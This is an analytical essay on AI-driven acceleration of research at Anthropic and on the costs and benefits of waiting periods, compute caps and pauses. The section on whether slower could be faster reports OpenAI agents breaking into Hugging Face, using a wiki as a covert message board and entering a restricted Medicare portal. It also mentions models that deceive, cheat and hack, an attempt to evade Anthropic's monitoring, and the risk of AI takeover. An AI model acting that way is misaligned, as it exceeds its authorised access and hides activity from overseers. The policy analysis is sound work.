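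### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best measurement of the current pace comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that the pace since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

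Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

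Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. Brinton put the best of these models about five points ahead of Anthropic's best public one on average. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before.

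Anthropic's public and private accounts of its progress also differ. Its public August report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, which put the central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts as "dramatic" acceleration if AI is the cause, and can make outside review compulsory. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

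Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, also explains why researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Capabilities depend on software and training compute. If only the software is improving faster, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better software requires labour and experiments, and the experiments need chips. If labour and chips matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in software, or about four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, up from about four in the company's March poll.

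By the same arithmetic, a new model would have to more than double researchers' output to raise the pace of software progress by half. The jump from two to three in the first example would therefore require a big advance, and a 60-day wait for a more ordinary model would set progress back by less than 20 days.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, finding that AI's share falls below 50% once the additional chips bought for experiments are counted separately. A company has a strong reason to buy more of these chips when its researchers get faster. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its guess, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. If Tadepalli is right, a waiting period would slow research less than the modelling suggests, and a cap on computing power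 would work better.

### Rivals at home

If only one company waits, the world may gain much less time than the company loses. Suppose the leading company is 20 days ahead of its nearest rival and adopts a wait that eventually delays it by 37 days. The rival reaches the same point first, so the world gains only 20 days and the cautious company loses its lead. Any customers, staff and influence that go with the lead might also move to the rival.

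Investors did not seem to expect much damage from Anthropic's 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait and the training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and two weeks may be too short to affect profits.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a much stronger step, in which a leading company would stop its capabilities research and move staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, so it would not have to wait for everyone to agree on what counts as one. It would resume if other companies did not follow, which would limit the disadvantage of going first. However, it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, a difficulty Irving partly acknowledges.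 Its managers would be under pressure to conclude that they were not.

An industry-wide rule would avoid most of the competitive disadvantage of delay. If every frontier company waited 60 days, their ranking would probably change little, though a company with an unusually good new model would lose more from the wait than one with a minor update.

### China

An American rule would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei opposes stopping development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in research at only a few months. A 60-day wait that delayed superintelligence by 126 days could use up most or all of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down.

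Chinese companies might not be able to catch up if American ones slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that they would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. This argument is strongest if Chinese companies depend heavily on American work. It also implies that the American lead is fragile. As Parrack points out, a rival that steals the weights or copies the methods could catch up overnight, so the United States might protect its lead better by giving up some of it to improve security.

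Parrack mainly argues that the more important American advantage is in chips. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could therefore give up some of its lead and still keep pace. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

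A waiting period would preserve more of the American company's 3.5-fold advantage in computing power than a strict compute cap would. Suppose the company and its Chinese counterpart both spend 64% of their computing power on capabilities research, the share in Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a cap. If only the American company were then capped at 15%, it would have about 0.8 times as much computing power for this research as its counterpart. A waiting period leaves the chips available for research, although with an older model. Under either policy, the advantage would shrink if export controls failed.

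Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would like the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China but regards a pause as infeasible. They disagree partly about how soon anyone will know how to make very capable AI safe, which can't be determined from any of the delay models.

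### Later cures, slower defences and small companies

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each month of delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths, and a delay of 126 days would lead to about two million.

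That is an enormous loss, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. Two million is one in 4,000 of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. Medical researchers could also keep using the models already on sale, and might get more computing power if companies shifted it from research to customers. But if the extra months did not reduce the risk, people would die for no benefit.

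A wait can also slow defensive work. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If attackers had a model as good as a company's newest one, defenders would be at a disadvantage each day they couldn't use the new model. The effect depends on the rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts security work. Under Wang's version, engineers could use the new model to respond to an attack if the auditor agreed, but not for the routine repairs that might have prevented it.

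Case-by-case approval would probably burden small companies more than a fixed wait would, because the paperwork takes about the same amount of work whatever the company's size. If an application occupied ten people for a month, that would be 0.2% of the workforce at a company with 5,000 staff and 20% at one with 50.

A fixed wait could also be unfair to small companies. If the rule compared each new model only with the same company's previous one, a small company might have to wait before using a model weaker than those its competitors already sell. Exempting models below a capability threshold near the frontier would prevent this, as long as a regulator kept raising the threshold.

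### Whether a slower pace could be faster

Parrack suggests that pacing might slow the United States down little or not at all, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

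In the first example, a 14-day wait delays each generation by about five days. If a serious incident sets a company back six weeks, the wait would have to prevent roughly one incident every nine generations to save as much time as it takes. A 60-day wait, which delays each generation by 20 days, would have to prevent about one every two generations.

That seems plausible for the short wait, but only if waiting prevents incidents. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability, a kind of test that most waiting rules would allow on the first day. A rushed company could also take the same risks after the wait. Parrack's evidence is therefore better support for more careful testing than for a fixed delay, and it comes mainly from one company in one year.

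### What to do with the time

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's model predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The security team gets at least six extra weeks before there are any new weights to steal, and how much safety this adds depends almost entirely on what the team does with the time.

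A company could also wait 60 days and learn nothing. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these faults.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study where the computing power for more safety research should come from. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new capability, but society also spends longer exposed to each level of risk. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the model, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule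 Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

In this model, nearly all the safety comes from the extra research rather than the delay. The exact percentages are unreliable, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to make AI safer by a given amount. More chips also can't speed up some research, such as a month-long test of how agents behave.

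Several pieces of safety work from 2026 suggest what would fit into a wait.

| Work | Time it took | Would 14 days be enough? | Would 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| On-site investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 6 days | Yes | Yes |
| A METR employee's attempt to get past Anthropic's monitoring | 3 weeks | No | Yes |
| First phase of UK AISI's security improvements | About 2 months | No | Just about |
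| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | 11 weeks | No | No, but 90 would be |

Two weeks is enough to look for obvious faults, but not to test the defences thoroughly and then fix them. Sixty days would allow one round of testing and fixing if the staff and outside evaluators were ready on the first day. No one can predict how long work on basic questions will take, such as how to tell whether a model shares its developers' aims. Dean and Larsen think even the year of delay they expect from a compute cap would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They would use that year to put more lasting policies in place.

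According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, and could even shorten it. This could happen, for example, if companies keep collecting chips and ideas during the pause, then advance faster afterwards. Since nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come, the essay favours limits that a government can adjust as it learns more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. An agency could similarly lengthen Amodei's waiting period if tests began to find worse faults.
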